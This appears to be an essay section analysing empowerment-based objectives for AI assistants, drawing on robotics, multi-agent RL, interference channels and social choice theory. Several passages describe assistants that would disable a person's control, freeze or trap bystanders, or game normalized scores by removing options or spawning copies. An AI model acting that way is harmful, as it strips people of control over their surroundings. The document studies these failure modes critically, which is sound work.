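Including the companion's own score also made it tend to stay out of the player's line of fire, because it treated every action open to the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by making the companion ignore player actions likely to kill it.

The characters in the game have almost the same abilities. Each can move in four directions, shoot or do nothing, which makes six actions. The companion looks two steps ahead, so empowerment is at most about 5.2 bits. After weighting, the player's term is at most 2.6 and the companion's at most 1.0. If one of them had to die, the companion would lose less of its objective by dying itself, since the transfer term would disappear either way.

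But if the companion had 1,000 commands with distinguishable results, its maximum empowerment would be 19.9 bits, and its weighted term could reach 4.0. With the same weights, it could then have reason to let the player die. Guckelsberger and colleagues did not test such a companion, and they warn that their weights may not suit other games. One alternative they suggest is a strict priority order with the player's empowerment first.

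Salge and Polani consider a similar ordering in their proposal to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. They replace protection with the person's empowerment and self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment. They replace obedience with the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot responds reliably to what the person does.

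Salge and Polani reject a strict order because some action will almost always raise the person's empowerment by a tiny amount, so the robot would never consider the other two scores. To show why this could be a mistake, they imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict order would protect the person from the scratch, although people would later miss the robots' help. A weighted sum allows such trade-offs, but they see no obvious way to choose weights that aren't arbitrary. They expect a bit of the person's own empowerment to be worth more than a bit of the person's influence over the robot.

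Salge and Polani suggest treating the two robot-related scores as stand-ins for the person's long-term empowerment. A robot that looked far enough ahead would maintain itself because it would be useful to the person later. If that is right, a designer could leave out the robot's score, and a program would get no credit for extra abilities that never benefited anyone. Looking far enough ahead is difficult, however, because the computation grows rapidly with the horizon. Salge and Polani consider human empowerment best suited to preventing immediate obstruction or harm.

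Their simulations test the scores one at a time. In one, a robot can block a laser beam that bars a person's way, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in front of the beam. In another, the robot copies the movements of a person it can see, which gives that person more influence over the robot. Each simulation has one person and one robot, and none tests how to weight the scores if the robot is far more capable than the person or if there are many robots.

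In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, Van der Heiden and colleagues train teams of software agents to respond to one another by adding an empowerment bonus to the task reward. They do not weight agents individually. For small groups, the bonus can be transfer empowerment, here meaning the channel capacity from one agent's action to another agent's next action, summed over all the other agents. For larger groups, they use joint empowerment, which scores the whole team as one agent.

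In a task where three agents had to reach three different landmarks, adding a joint empowerment bonus to training raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a harder task, one agent had to guide another past obstacles to one of six possible targets using only five symbols. Adding a transfer empowerment bonus raised the rate of reaching the target from 40.5% to 61.1%. Van der Heiden and colleagues left cooperation with humans to future work.

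Those results are little help in deciding how to share resources fairly, because the agents had a common task and received the same reward, so a gain for one was usually a gain for all. Joint empowerment avoids counting the same influence twice, and would correctly give 4 bits to the 100 copies that write to one setting. But it still allows software to displace people. If a person has 2 bits and a program has 20 through independent channels, their joint empowerment is 22 bits. An assistant could remove both of the person's bits, give the program 3 more, and raise the joint score to 23.

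Yang and colleagues tested a sum with equal weights, but on a simulated user and bystander who moved around the same grid in the same way. They call the choice of weights non-trivial even in this setting.

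## How one agent's actions reduce another's empowerment

When an assistant divides a fixed resource, each unit it gives to software is one a person doesn't get. Software can also reduce a person's existing control by acting on the same things. If a program reprices a shop's goods every minute, the shopkeeper's own price changes have little lasting effect.

### Other agents' actions as noise

When two radio links use the same frequency, each transmitter's signal reaches the other link's receiver as noise. Engineers call this an interference channel. Shah and colleagues use it to model empowerment in groups. In their model, each agent's actions send a signal to its own future state and add noise to the channel of every other agent they affect.

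The calculation starts from what would happen if nobody acted. For each pair of agents, it then works out how far a small action by agent $m$ would shift the state of agent $n$ by the end of the horizon. If every agent controls and senses a single quantity, agent $n$'s empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{nn}P_n}{N_n + \sum_{m \ne n} g_{nm}P_m}\right).$$

Here $P_n$ is agent $n$'s power budget, which limits the variance of its actions, and $N_n$ is the variance of the noise in its sensor. The number $g_{nn}$ measures how strongly agent $n$'s own actions affect what it senses, and $g_{nm}$ measures how strongly agent $m$'s actions do. This is the earlier formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, except that other agents' actions now add to the noise.

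An agent with several ways to act must decide how to divide its budget among them. The best division depends on the noise affecting each one, which in turn depends on how the other agents divide their budgets. Shah and colleagues solve this with iterative water-filling. The agents take turns, each putting its budget where its signal will stand out most, given the others' current choices. The calculation stops when no agent's choice changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its choice alone.

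Each agent then uses these scores to choose its real action. It tries to raise either its own empowerment, which Shah and colleagues call egoistic, or another agent's, which they call altruistic.

### A person and a program in one office

Suppose a person and a program both influence the temperature of an office, and both read the same thermometer. As illustrative numbers, the person can shift the temperature by about 1 degree with a small heater and a fan, and the weather shifts it unpredictably by about as much. The person's signal and the weather's noise each have a variance of 1, so without the program the person has $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits of empowerment. The program runs the building's heating and can shift the temperature by about 10 degrees, with a variance of 99.

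| Who acts | Person | Program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 0.007 bits | 2.83 bits | 2.84 bits |
| Program only | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

When the program joins in, the person loses almost 99% of their empowerment, but the sum rises more than fivefold. An assistant that maximizes the plain sum would therefore switch the program on. It would also unplug the heater and the fan, because that would reduce the person's empowerment by only 0.007 bits and increase the program's by another 0.49 bits.

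The person also loses a lot of practical control. Suppose they want the office warmer than usual and turn the heater up by 1 degree. If only the weather interferes, the office ends up warmer than usual 84% of the time. If the program also acts at random across its full range, that falls to 54%, little better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that empowerment limits how reliably a person can attain whichever of several mutually exclusive goals they have. A fall to nearly zero bits is therefore strong evidence of lost control.

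A partial fall in empowerment is weaker evidence. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with two measures based on goals. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

Iterative water-filling applies if the program can also heat a second office, which the person can't affect. The program first splits its strength evenly, 49.5 to each office. The person uses all of theirs in the first office, which raises the noise the program faces there from 1 to 2. The program then shifts to 49 in the first office and 50 in the second. Neither can gain by changing again, so this is the equilibrium.

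The program still interferes with the person almost as much as before, leaving the person only 0.014 bits of empowerment. If the program left the first office alone, the person would have 0.5 bits again, but the program's empowerment would drop from 5.17 bits to 3.32. A weighted sum would favor this only if the person's weight were more than about 3.8 times the program's.

### When the highest total silences one agent

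Radio engineers face the same problem when they try to maximize a network's total data rate. *Binary Power Control for Multi-Cell Capacity Maximization* (Gjendemsjø, Øien and Gesbert) shows that, for two links that treat each other's signals as noise, the total is always highest either when both transmit at full power or when one does and the other stays at its minimum. If that minimum is zero, the second link is silent.

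Interference can be so strong that adding a second link reduces the total data rate. Gjendemsjø and colleagues simulated small urban cells and found that a single cell carried about 12 bits per second per hertz of radio spectrum, while two cells at full power together carried about 9. When the network could turn either one off, the average rose to about 13.

In the office, the total is highest when the person is silent, and this would be true even if the program were much less than 99 times as strong as the person. If the person's strength stays at 1, the total is higher without them whenever the program's strength exceeds 1.41.

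If one bit of the person's empowerment counts for less than about 6.6 bits of the program's, the weighted sum is highest when the person is silent. If it counts for more, the sum is highest when the program is silent. No weight makes the sum highest when both act.

Interference also reverses the logarithm's usual effect of spreading resources out. Suppose an assistant can divide a total strength of 100 between two equally capable agents. If they heat separate offices, total empowerment is 5.67 bits with an even split and 3.33 bits if one agent gets everything. If they heat the same office, an even split gives only 0.99 bits, while giving everything to one agent still gives 3.33. The total is then highest when one agent has all the strength, and a slight advantage for either agent is enough to determine which agent should get it.

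Ul Hassan, Yuen and colleagues (2014), in *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels*, derive a rule for when two links should share a power supply. Applied to the two agents, the rule favors sharing only if so little heat leaks between their offices that each agent's actions contribute less than about 9% as much variance to the other's office as to its own.

Both agents may be able to do better than the equilibrium. *Bargaining over the interference channel* reports simulations in which cooperation did significantly better than the competitive equilibrium. In the office, the person and the program could take turns. If the program had the thermostat 86% of the time and the person had the room to themselves for the other 14%, the program would average 2.86 bits and the person 0.07. Both would have more bits than when they act at once. The person would have almost ten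 times as many, but still only a seventh of what they had before the program arrived.

Guaranteeing the person a minimum level of empowerment would protect them better, but the program would have to be much weaker. To leave the person 0.25 bits of empowerment while both act, the program would have to reduce its strength from 99 to about 1.4.

### When the other agent's actions are known

The person's loss in the office depends partly on what they know. Etkin, Tse and Wang (2008), in *Gaussian Interference Channel Capacity to Within One Bit*, point out that interference carries information and has a structure that a receiver can exploit. If the interference is strong enough, the receiver can decode it first, subtract it, and then read its own signal as if there had been no interference.

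A person who could read an exact log of the heating program's actions could also subtract the program's effect from the thermometer reading and see what difference their own heater had made. Their score would return to 0.5 bits, and the program's would stay at 2.83 bits.

The temperature would still swing by 10 degrees. The person could tell what they had contributed but couldn't make the room comfortable. Even if the program announced its setting in advance, their heater could offset only about 1 degree of the swing. A log therefore restores the person's empowerment score but little of their effective power.

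In 2012, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, worked out how much influence two agents can have at once. They describe the environment as a choke point, because information from both agents' actions has to pass through it before it reaches anyone's sensors. If $A$ and $B$ are the two agents' actions and $R$ is the resulting state, their influence in bits, $r_A$ and $r_B$, must satisfy

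$$r_A \le I(A;R|B), \qquad r_B \le I(B;R|A), \qquad r_A + r_B \le I(A,B;R).$$

The first limit is the influence one agent has when the other's action is known. In the office, this limit is 0.5 bits for the person and 3.32 bits for the program, a total of 3.82 bits. But together they are limited to 3.33 bits, so they can't both reach their maximum at once. Capdepuy and colleagues find that this is usually the case.

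A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. Flipping either switch changes the light, and flipping both leaves it as it was. If a program flips one switch at random and the person doesn't know whether it has, the person can't influence whether the light ends up on, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If they know what the program has done, their empowerment is 1 bit. The light can hold only 1 bit, which the two agents have to share.

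A small change in the actions available to agents can determine whether they interfere with each other. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a strip of tiles where they could collide but couldn't share a tile. When the agents could only move left or right, each had a full bit of empowerment, even if they started side by side. When they could also stay put, agents that started side by side interfered with each other. Their combined empowerment was 2.5 bits if they acted independently and about 2.58 bits if they coordinated. With two empty tiles between them, they didn't interfere, and their combined empowerment was about 3.17 bits.

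So extra options can create interference where there was none, even as they raise the total. These calculations cover a single step with two agents who see the whole environment, and Capdepuy and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in other situations.

### Whether potential interference counts

In Shah and colleagues' model, the noise in a person's channel comes from the full range of actions that a program would use to maximize its own capacity. The person's score therefore falls as soon as the program becomes able to interfere, even if it never does. A heating program counts as a large source of noise even if it never changes the setting.

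Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead calculate a person's empowerment from the policy that the robot actually follows. A program that keeps its setting constant then adds no noise, so the person in the office keeps their 0.5 bits. This method describes the person's present control better, but it doesn't account for the program's ability to take that control away at any moment.

A predictable program can remove a person's control. A thermostat that reverses every change the person makes is perfectly predictable, but once it has acted, the temperature is the same whatever the person did. A calculation that treats other agents' actions as independent noise won't detect this loss of control, because the thermostat's actions depend on the person's. To detect such losses, a designer must model how the software responds to people as well as how much it can do.

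### Linked pendulums and a flock with one leader

Shah and colleagues tested their model on two simulated pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon, and varied the maximum torque (turning force) of each. Each agent could apply torque only at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. The agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than the stronger agent had in the unequal case. No egoistic agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units reached the upright position.

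When the right-hand agent instead acted altruistically, to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent could get upright at many torque levels where it couldn't have done so alone. The stronger the right-hand agent was, the less torque the left-hand agent needed. A strong agent's effect on a weak one therefore depended on whose empowerment the strong agent was trying to raise.

The altruistic agent resembles an assistant that gives its own empowerment no weight. Shah and colleagues didn't test an agent that maximizes the sum of both scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an agent would help the weaker pendulum or restrain it. The pendulums differ only in strength, but software may also differ from people in speed and number of options.

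A second set of experiments used a simulated flock. Each agent moved at constant speed and tended to turn toward the heading of its neighbors, but could also control how it turned. Its sensor registered only its own heading. Without empowerment-seeking, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell as each agent lost the ability to move in a different direction. When all 125 agents were egoistic, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment remained much higher.

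In another run with 100 agents, one egoistic agent was the leader and the other 99 acted only to raise its empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up much of their freedom of direction.

The followers restricted themselves without being told to. Their objective gave no weight to their own empowerment, so giving it up did not lower the objective's value. People's options could shrink in a similar way if a shared objective gave enough weight to one program. The flock is only an analogy, since its agents all have the same abilities and each controls only its heading.

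Agents in the flock interfered almost entirely with those nearby. One agent's average influence on another was more than 700 times as large in the nearest band of distances as in the next. With software, two agents are close in the equivalent sense if they act on the same files, accounts or markets, so a program on another continent may interfere with a person more than a program on that person's own computer.

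### Bystanders in Disempower-Grid

An assistant can also reduce another agent's empowerment without trying to raise its own. Yang and colleagues show this in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds where an assistant helps a user while a bystander goes about their own business. The first version of their paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), covered four example grids, and the current version reports results for 400 randomly generated layouts.

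Each layout is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that plan a short route to a goal. They don't compete, since each earns a reward for reaching its own goal. The assistant learns by trial and error to raise the user's score, and nothing in its training refers to the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

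The experiment covered four levels of capability, with 100 layouts at each level, and two objectives. One assistant maximized the user's empowerment over three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and tried to bring it about.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
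| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference had the highest rate, 96%. With the empowerment objective, the rate ranged from 27% to 56%, and it fell significantly when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

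How the bystander lost control also varied. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and moved into it. An assistant outside the grid left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed that corner. These assistants had no reason either to harm the bystander or to avoid harming it.

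Yang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the bystander's loss. Let $\eta$ be the number of extra harmful actions the assistant takes compared with a random assistant, with later actions counting for less. If the bystander loses at least $\delta$ from each harmful action and regains at most $\epsilon$ from everything else the assistant does, the total loss is at least $\eta\delta - \epsilon$. The loss therefore depends on how often the assistant takes harmful actions, not just on whether they are available.

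The low rate for the empowerment objective with freezing may partly reflect how the assistant estimates empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment estimate assumes that the bystander will keep moving at random, which lowers the estimated benefit of a freeze. In the interference-channel model, however, silencing another agent raises the user's empowerment whenever that agent disturbs what the user senses. A more accurate estimate could therefore give the assistant more reason to freeze the bystander.

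As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which each agent had to pick up a key before going to its goal. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximized the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell.

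Counting the bystander equally therefore helped it in only about half the layouts where it had lost control, and the improvement reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this tradeoff is a flaw, since an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect others might be better for society.

The user and the bystander have the same abilities, so the experiment doesn't show how equal weights would work between a person and a far more capable program. No real people took part in the pendulum, flock or grid experiments, and the user study by Ellis and colleagues didn't count any AI agents' empowerment.

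Yang and colleagues add that an assistant can use the sum only if it knows which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Because software's commands are often documented and people's options mostly aren't, an assistant could know more about what programs would lose than about what people would lose.

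## Normalizing each agent's score

Equal weights were a reasonable choice for the user and the bystander in Disempower-Grid because both had the same abilities, and so the same range of scores. If a person's score can reach 20 bits and a program's can reach 2,000, an ordinary change in the program's score may exceed everything that could ever happen to the person's. Per-agent normalization rescales the scores before the assistant adds them:

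$$W = \sum_i \frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{D_i}.$$

Normalizing divides each agent's score by its own denominator $D_i$, in bits, which gives agent $i$ the weight $1/D_i$. It is therefore a way to calculate the weights instead of choosing them by hand.

### Choosing a denominator

The main candidates give these normalized scores:

$$\frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{M_i}, \qquad \frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{T_i \log_2 |\mathcal{A}_i|}, \qquad \frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{\mathcal{E}_i(0)}, \qquad \frac{\mathcal{E}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

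$M_i$ is the greatest empowerment agent $i$ could attain. Dividing the agent's empowerment by $M_i$ gives a score of 1 both to a person at their freest and to a program with every permission it could use. If an agent's empowerment never falls to zero, the designer can instead subtract its lowest possible value and divide by the range, so every agent's score runs from 0 to 1.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give $T_i \log_2 |\mathcal{A}_i|$, the capacity of an agent's action channel, as the upper limit on its empowerment. If we divide each agent's empowerment by this limit, a person with four actions and a program with a million both score 1 when every sequence of actions leads to a different result. The limit is easy to calculate for a program with a documented list of commands, but a person's limit is hard to calculate.

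Dividing by $\mathcal{E}_i(0)$, the agent's empowerment at the start, makes doubling a person's empowerment count the same as doubling a program's. It also gives enormous weight to agents that start with almost no empowerment. If a program starts in a sandbox with 1 bit, then gets out and reaches 1,000 bits, its score rises to 1,000. A person who started with 10 bits would need 10,000 bits to match it.

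$\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's empowerment across the situations it might be in. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives every agent's score the same variance, so a typical change in a person's empowerment counts as much as a typical change in a program's.

Suppose an assistant can raise either a person's empowerment from 10 to 12 bits or a program's from 1,000 to 1,100 bits. The person could reach at most 20 bits and the program 2,000. Suppose also that the person has 16 actions at each of 10 steps, for a channel capacity of 40 bits, and the program has 1,024 commands at each of 1,000 steps, for 10,000 bits. The person's empowerment typically varies by 4 bits and the program's by 50.

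| Divide by | Person's gain | Program's gain | Fewest such programs that outweigh the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Greatest attainable empowerment | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Capacity of the action channel | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Starting level | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Under the plain sum, the assistant helps the program, but dividing each agent's empowerment by the greatest it can attain makes the assistant help the person. But if the same action would help three such programs, their normalized gains total 0.15 and the assistant helps them instead. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the assistant help even a single program, because a gain of 100 bits is unusually large for a program whose score rarely changes much.

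Normalization also changes how the assistant would divide 1,000 units of computing time between a person and a program that adds 2 bits to a lasting record with each unit. Under the plain sum, the person got nothing. The program could attain at most 2,000 bits and the person about 10. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the person about 144 units.

Normalization helps the person less in the shared office. The person can attain 0.5 bits if they alone affect the temperature, and the heating program can attain 3.32 bits if it alone does, so either one acting alone has a normalized score of 1. When both act, their normalized scores add up to only 0.87. The assistant therefore still prefers to stop one of them from affecting the temperature, but is now indifferent about which.

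### What relative utilitarianism assumes

Economists have studied the same operation on utilities, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and add the results. They show that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms weaker than the ones Kenneth Arrow proved inconsistent.

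Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from a condition about conflicts between two people. If one person prefers outcome A to outcome B exactly as strongly as the other prefers B to A, and everyone else is indifferent, then society should be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a person's preference as a fraction of the range from that person's worst outcome to their best. Applied to empowerment, the condition would make an assistant indifferent between giving the person in the example 2 more bits and giving the program 200 more, since each gain is a tenth of what that agent could attain.

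Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their method treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they defend this as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. Many people would accept the principle for human beings. Applying it to software means assuming that a program with all its permissions matters as much as a person with all their freedoms. The axioms can't justify that assumption, because they take as given which individuals count.

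Utilities have no common unit, so economists need a way to put them on one scale. Empowerment is already measured in bits, so a designer who normalizes it is choosing to set aside an available comparison. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) describes a reason to do so, which is that it may be unfair to give a utility monster so much influence over everyone's decisions, even if its preferences really are far stronger than anyone else's.

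### Range or variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a normalization that gives everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they expect the arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. They argue against scaling every theory from 0 to 1, using the example of Sophie, who must decide whether to lie to a murderer to save her family.

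Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that forbids all lying. Once both theories' scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, telling one lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie should therefore not lie to the murderer, even if her confidence in the second theory were far below 1%. The absolutist theory has too much influence because it gives nearly every option a score at the top or bottom of its range.

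Software often has scores of this kind. Suppose a program's score is 1,000 bits with a certain permission and 0 without it, and the two cases are equally likely. A person's score is 9 bits in 49% of situations, 11 bits in another 49%, 0 bits in 1% and 20 bits in 1%. If each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, granting the permission adds 1 to the program's score, while raising the person from 9 bits to 11 adds only 0.1, so the program's change counts for ten times as much. If each score is instead divided by its standard deviation, which is 500 bits for the program and about 1.7 for the person, the program's change counts for only 1.7 times as much.

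Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for equalizing variance. In one, they represent each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for its score of each option. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice. Any other theory's straight-line distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equalizing variance puts these other theories equally far from having no influence. If they instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the scale from 0 to 1.

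Their other argument is based on voting power. They ask how much a slight increase in a theory's weight would improve the expected decision by that theory's own standard, and show that only variance normalization makes this improvement the same for every theory. If they count only how often the increase changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument supports a different method, which equalizes the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

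Giving every agent equal weight is harder to justify when some of the agents are trivial. Suppose a light timer's empowerment varies only between 1 and 1.1 bits. Whether the designer equalizes ranges or variances, the assistant will treat that tenth of a bit as comparable to large changes in a person's empowerment. Dividing by the greatest attainable empowerment, without subtracting the minimum, avoids this problem because the timer's normalized score can then rise by only about 0.09, from 0.91 to 1.

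### When the assistant can change the denominator

The most empowerment an agent could attain depends partly on what the assistant does. Suppose a person has 10 bits of empowerment and could reach 20 by learning to use a new tool, so their normalized score is 0.5. If the assistant removes the tool, the most they could attain falls to 10 bits and their score rises to 1, even though they have gained no new abilities and have lost the chance to do more.

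The score can rise even while the person loses control. If the assistant cuts current empowerment from 10 to 8 bits and the maximum from 20 to 10, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It rises whenever the maximum falls by a larger percentage than current empowerment does. An assistant can also lower the score by opening up new possibilities. If a better tool would eventually let the person reach 40 bits, but their current empowerment is still 10 when they get it, their score drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

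Other denominators have the same weakness if the assistant recalculates them as it goes along. Suppose a person has 16 buttons and four lamps, with four buttons wired to each lamp. The person has 2 bits of empowerment out of a channel capacity of 4, for a score of 0.5. If the assistant disconnects all but two buttons, each with its own lamp, the person's empowerment falls to 1 bit, but the channel capacity also falls to 1, so the score rises to a perfect 1.

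If the assistant resets the starting level every day, it could even raise the total score by taking control away from a person and then returning it. If a person's empowerment stays at 10 bits for two days, their daily scores are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If the assistant halves it on the first day and restores it on the second, the scores are 0.5 and 2, for a total of 2.5.

An extreme case is to normalize over only the options available in the current decision. When there are two options, each agent then gets one full vote for the option it does better under, however small the difference. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by Pearce in which four children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which only the second option would cure. If only these two options set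 each child's scale, the first option wins by four votes to one. If each child's scale also includes outcomes in which that child dies, a difference of one toy changes the child's score very little.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical method that normalizes within each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. For example, three agents' empowerment might rank three settings, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two agents do better under A than B, two under B than C, and two under C than A. An assistant that considered two settings at a time could switch between them indefinitely.

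### Whether a fixed denominator is enough

The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the denominator in advance. If it is fixed at 20 bits, a person with 10 bits scores 0.5 whether or not the assistant removes the tool, so the assistant gains nothing by removing it. But the assistant may still have no reason to keep the tool, because losing it lowers the objective only if the assistant plans far enough ahead to include the time when the person would have used it.

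Peitler and Schlag show that normalizing over only the available options prevents preferences about unavailable options from affecting the ranking, while normalizing over every possible option, available or not, ensures that removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the rest rank. They also show that no rule meeting their other conditions has both properties. An assistant can change which options will be available later, so the designer has good reason to normalize over every possible option, even though outcomes nobody can currently choose will then affect the weights.

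Someone still has to decide what is possible for each agent. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could freely choose the set of relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision. Suppose the designer decides that a person with hired helpers and better tools could reach 60 bits instead of 20. The person's gain from 10 to 12 bits then counts for only 0.03, less than a single program's 0.05. The higher the designer sets a person's maximum, the less weight the objective gives to what the assistant can do for that person now.

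The greatest attainable empowerment also depends on the sensor, including the noise that Shah and colleagues add to it. Suppose a program can set a price between $0 and $10, and the assistant could extend the range to $100. The extension adds 3.3 bits of empowerment whether the sensor registers cents or six decimal places. But the greatest attainable empowerment is 13.3 bits with cents and 26.6 bits with six decimal places, so the normalized gain is 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Normalizing therefore makes the gain depend on the sensor's precision, which doesn't affect the gain in the plain sum.

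Agents or their owners may also misreport what is possible. An owner who tells the assistant that a program can reach only 1,100 bits, when it could reach 2,000, raises the program's gain in the original example from 0.05 to 0.09. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that if a normalization always leads to choices that can't be improved for one party without hurting another, it is vulnerable to lying unless one party decides everything.

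A fixed denominator also goes out of date. If an upgrade lets the program reach 20,000 bits while its denominator stays at 2,000, its score can rise to 10, while the person's maximum is still 1. The designer could raise the denominator after each upgrade, but then the timing of these changes affects how much the program counts, and the original problem returns if the assistant controls that timing.

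### Copies, forks and sessions

Even perfect denominators don't settle how many agents there are. In the original example, two programs that each gain 0.05 tie with the person, and a third would give the programs the larger total. An owner could add the third by starting another copy, modifying a copy slightly (a fork), or opening a parallel session of the same model.

A normalized sum is easier to exploit than a plain sum because splitting one program into many agents gives it more weight. Suppose a program has 100 independent accounts and its empowerment rises from 1,000 to 1,100 bits out of a possible 2,000. If its owner runs each account as a separate agent, each agent's empowerment rises from 10 to 11 bits out of 20. The plain sum rises by 100 bits either way. The normalized sum rises by 0.05 for the single program and by 5 for the hundred agents, although the software can do exactly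 the same things.

The assistant's division of resources changes just as sharply. In an earlier example, a person got 8.9 of 1,000 units because the software consisted of 100 agents, or one program with 100 channels, that all benefited from each unit. Dividing each agent's score by its greatest attainable value raises the person's share to 500 units if the designer treats the software as one program, but leaves it at 8.9 if the designer treats it as 100 agents.

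Relative utilitarianism doesn't solve this problem. Peitler and Schlag write that Dhillon and Mertens don't say how their rule applies when some individuals have identical preferences, as perfect copies might. Peitler and Schlag's own theorems cover this case and give each individual an equal share in the sum.

A discount for copies would also conflict with a central axiom of *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), which requires that the tradeoff between two individuals depend only on their own preferences. If starting a third copy lowers the weight of the first two relative to a person, the tradeoff between the person and the first copy changes even though neither one's preferences have. The axiom is attractive for human beings, because nobody should count for less when someone with similar wishes is born.

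### False names and clones

Online voting has a similar problem when people register under several names. Researchers call a rule false-name-proof if no one can ever gain by doing this. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that majority voting is not false-name-proof, since anyone can win by casting enough extra votes.

With two options, even the best false-name-proof rule is of little use. It picks an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin, so a hundred voters against one would get their way only half the time. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that with more options, any false-name-proof rule that treats all options alike and never makes abstaining better than voting must either choose an option at random or apply this unanimity rule to a randomly chosen pair.

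*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) covers voting rules that don't involve chance. If voters may have any preferences, no such rule can at once resist false names, ensure that voting is never worse than abstaining, and treat all options alike. Any such rule with the first two properties must also ignore who cast each vote. A designer who wants people's votes to count for more than software's must therefore be able to verify who is a person.

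These theorems concern votes, and an assistant that measures empowerment doesn't have to rely on anyone's report of how many bits a program has. But a normalized sum resembles a vote, because each new agent can raise the total by up to one point, and the person who benefits may also decide how many agents to start.

The results improve if extra identities cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, derive the best rule for two options when every vote after the first costs $c$, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have votes and the leading one is ahead by $d$, it wins with probability

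$$\min\left(1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,d\right).$$

With $c = 0.15$, three votes beat one 80% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the probability of choosing the option that most voters prefer approaches 100%.

Extra identities are cheap in software, however. If a decision is worth $1,000 to an owner and another session costs $1, then $c = 0.001$ and an option needs a 500-vote lead to guarantee a win. A hundred people voting against one program would get their way about 60% of the time. The rule also fails if voters who want the same thing share the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer show that if $c = 0.1$ and neither option has more than two-thirds support, the best rule that prevents this can choose the less popular option at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate.

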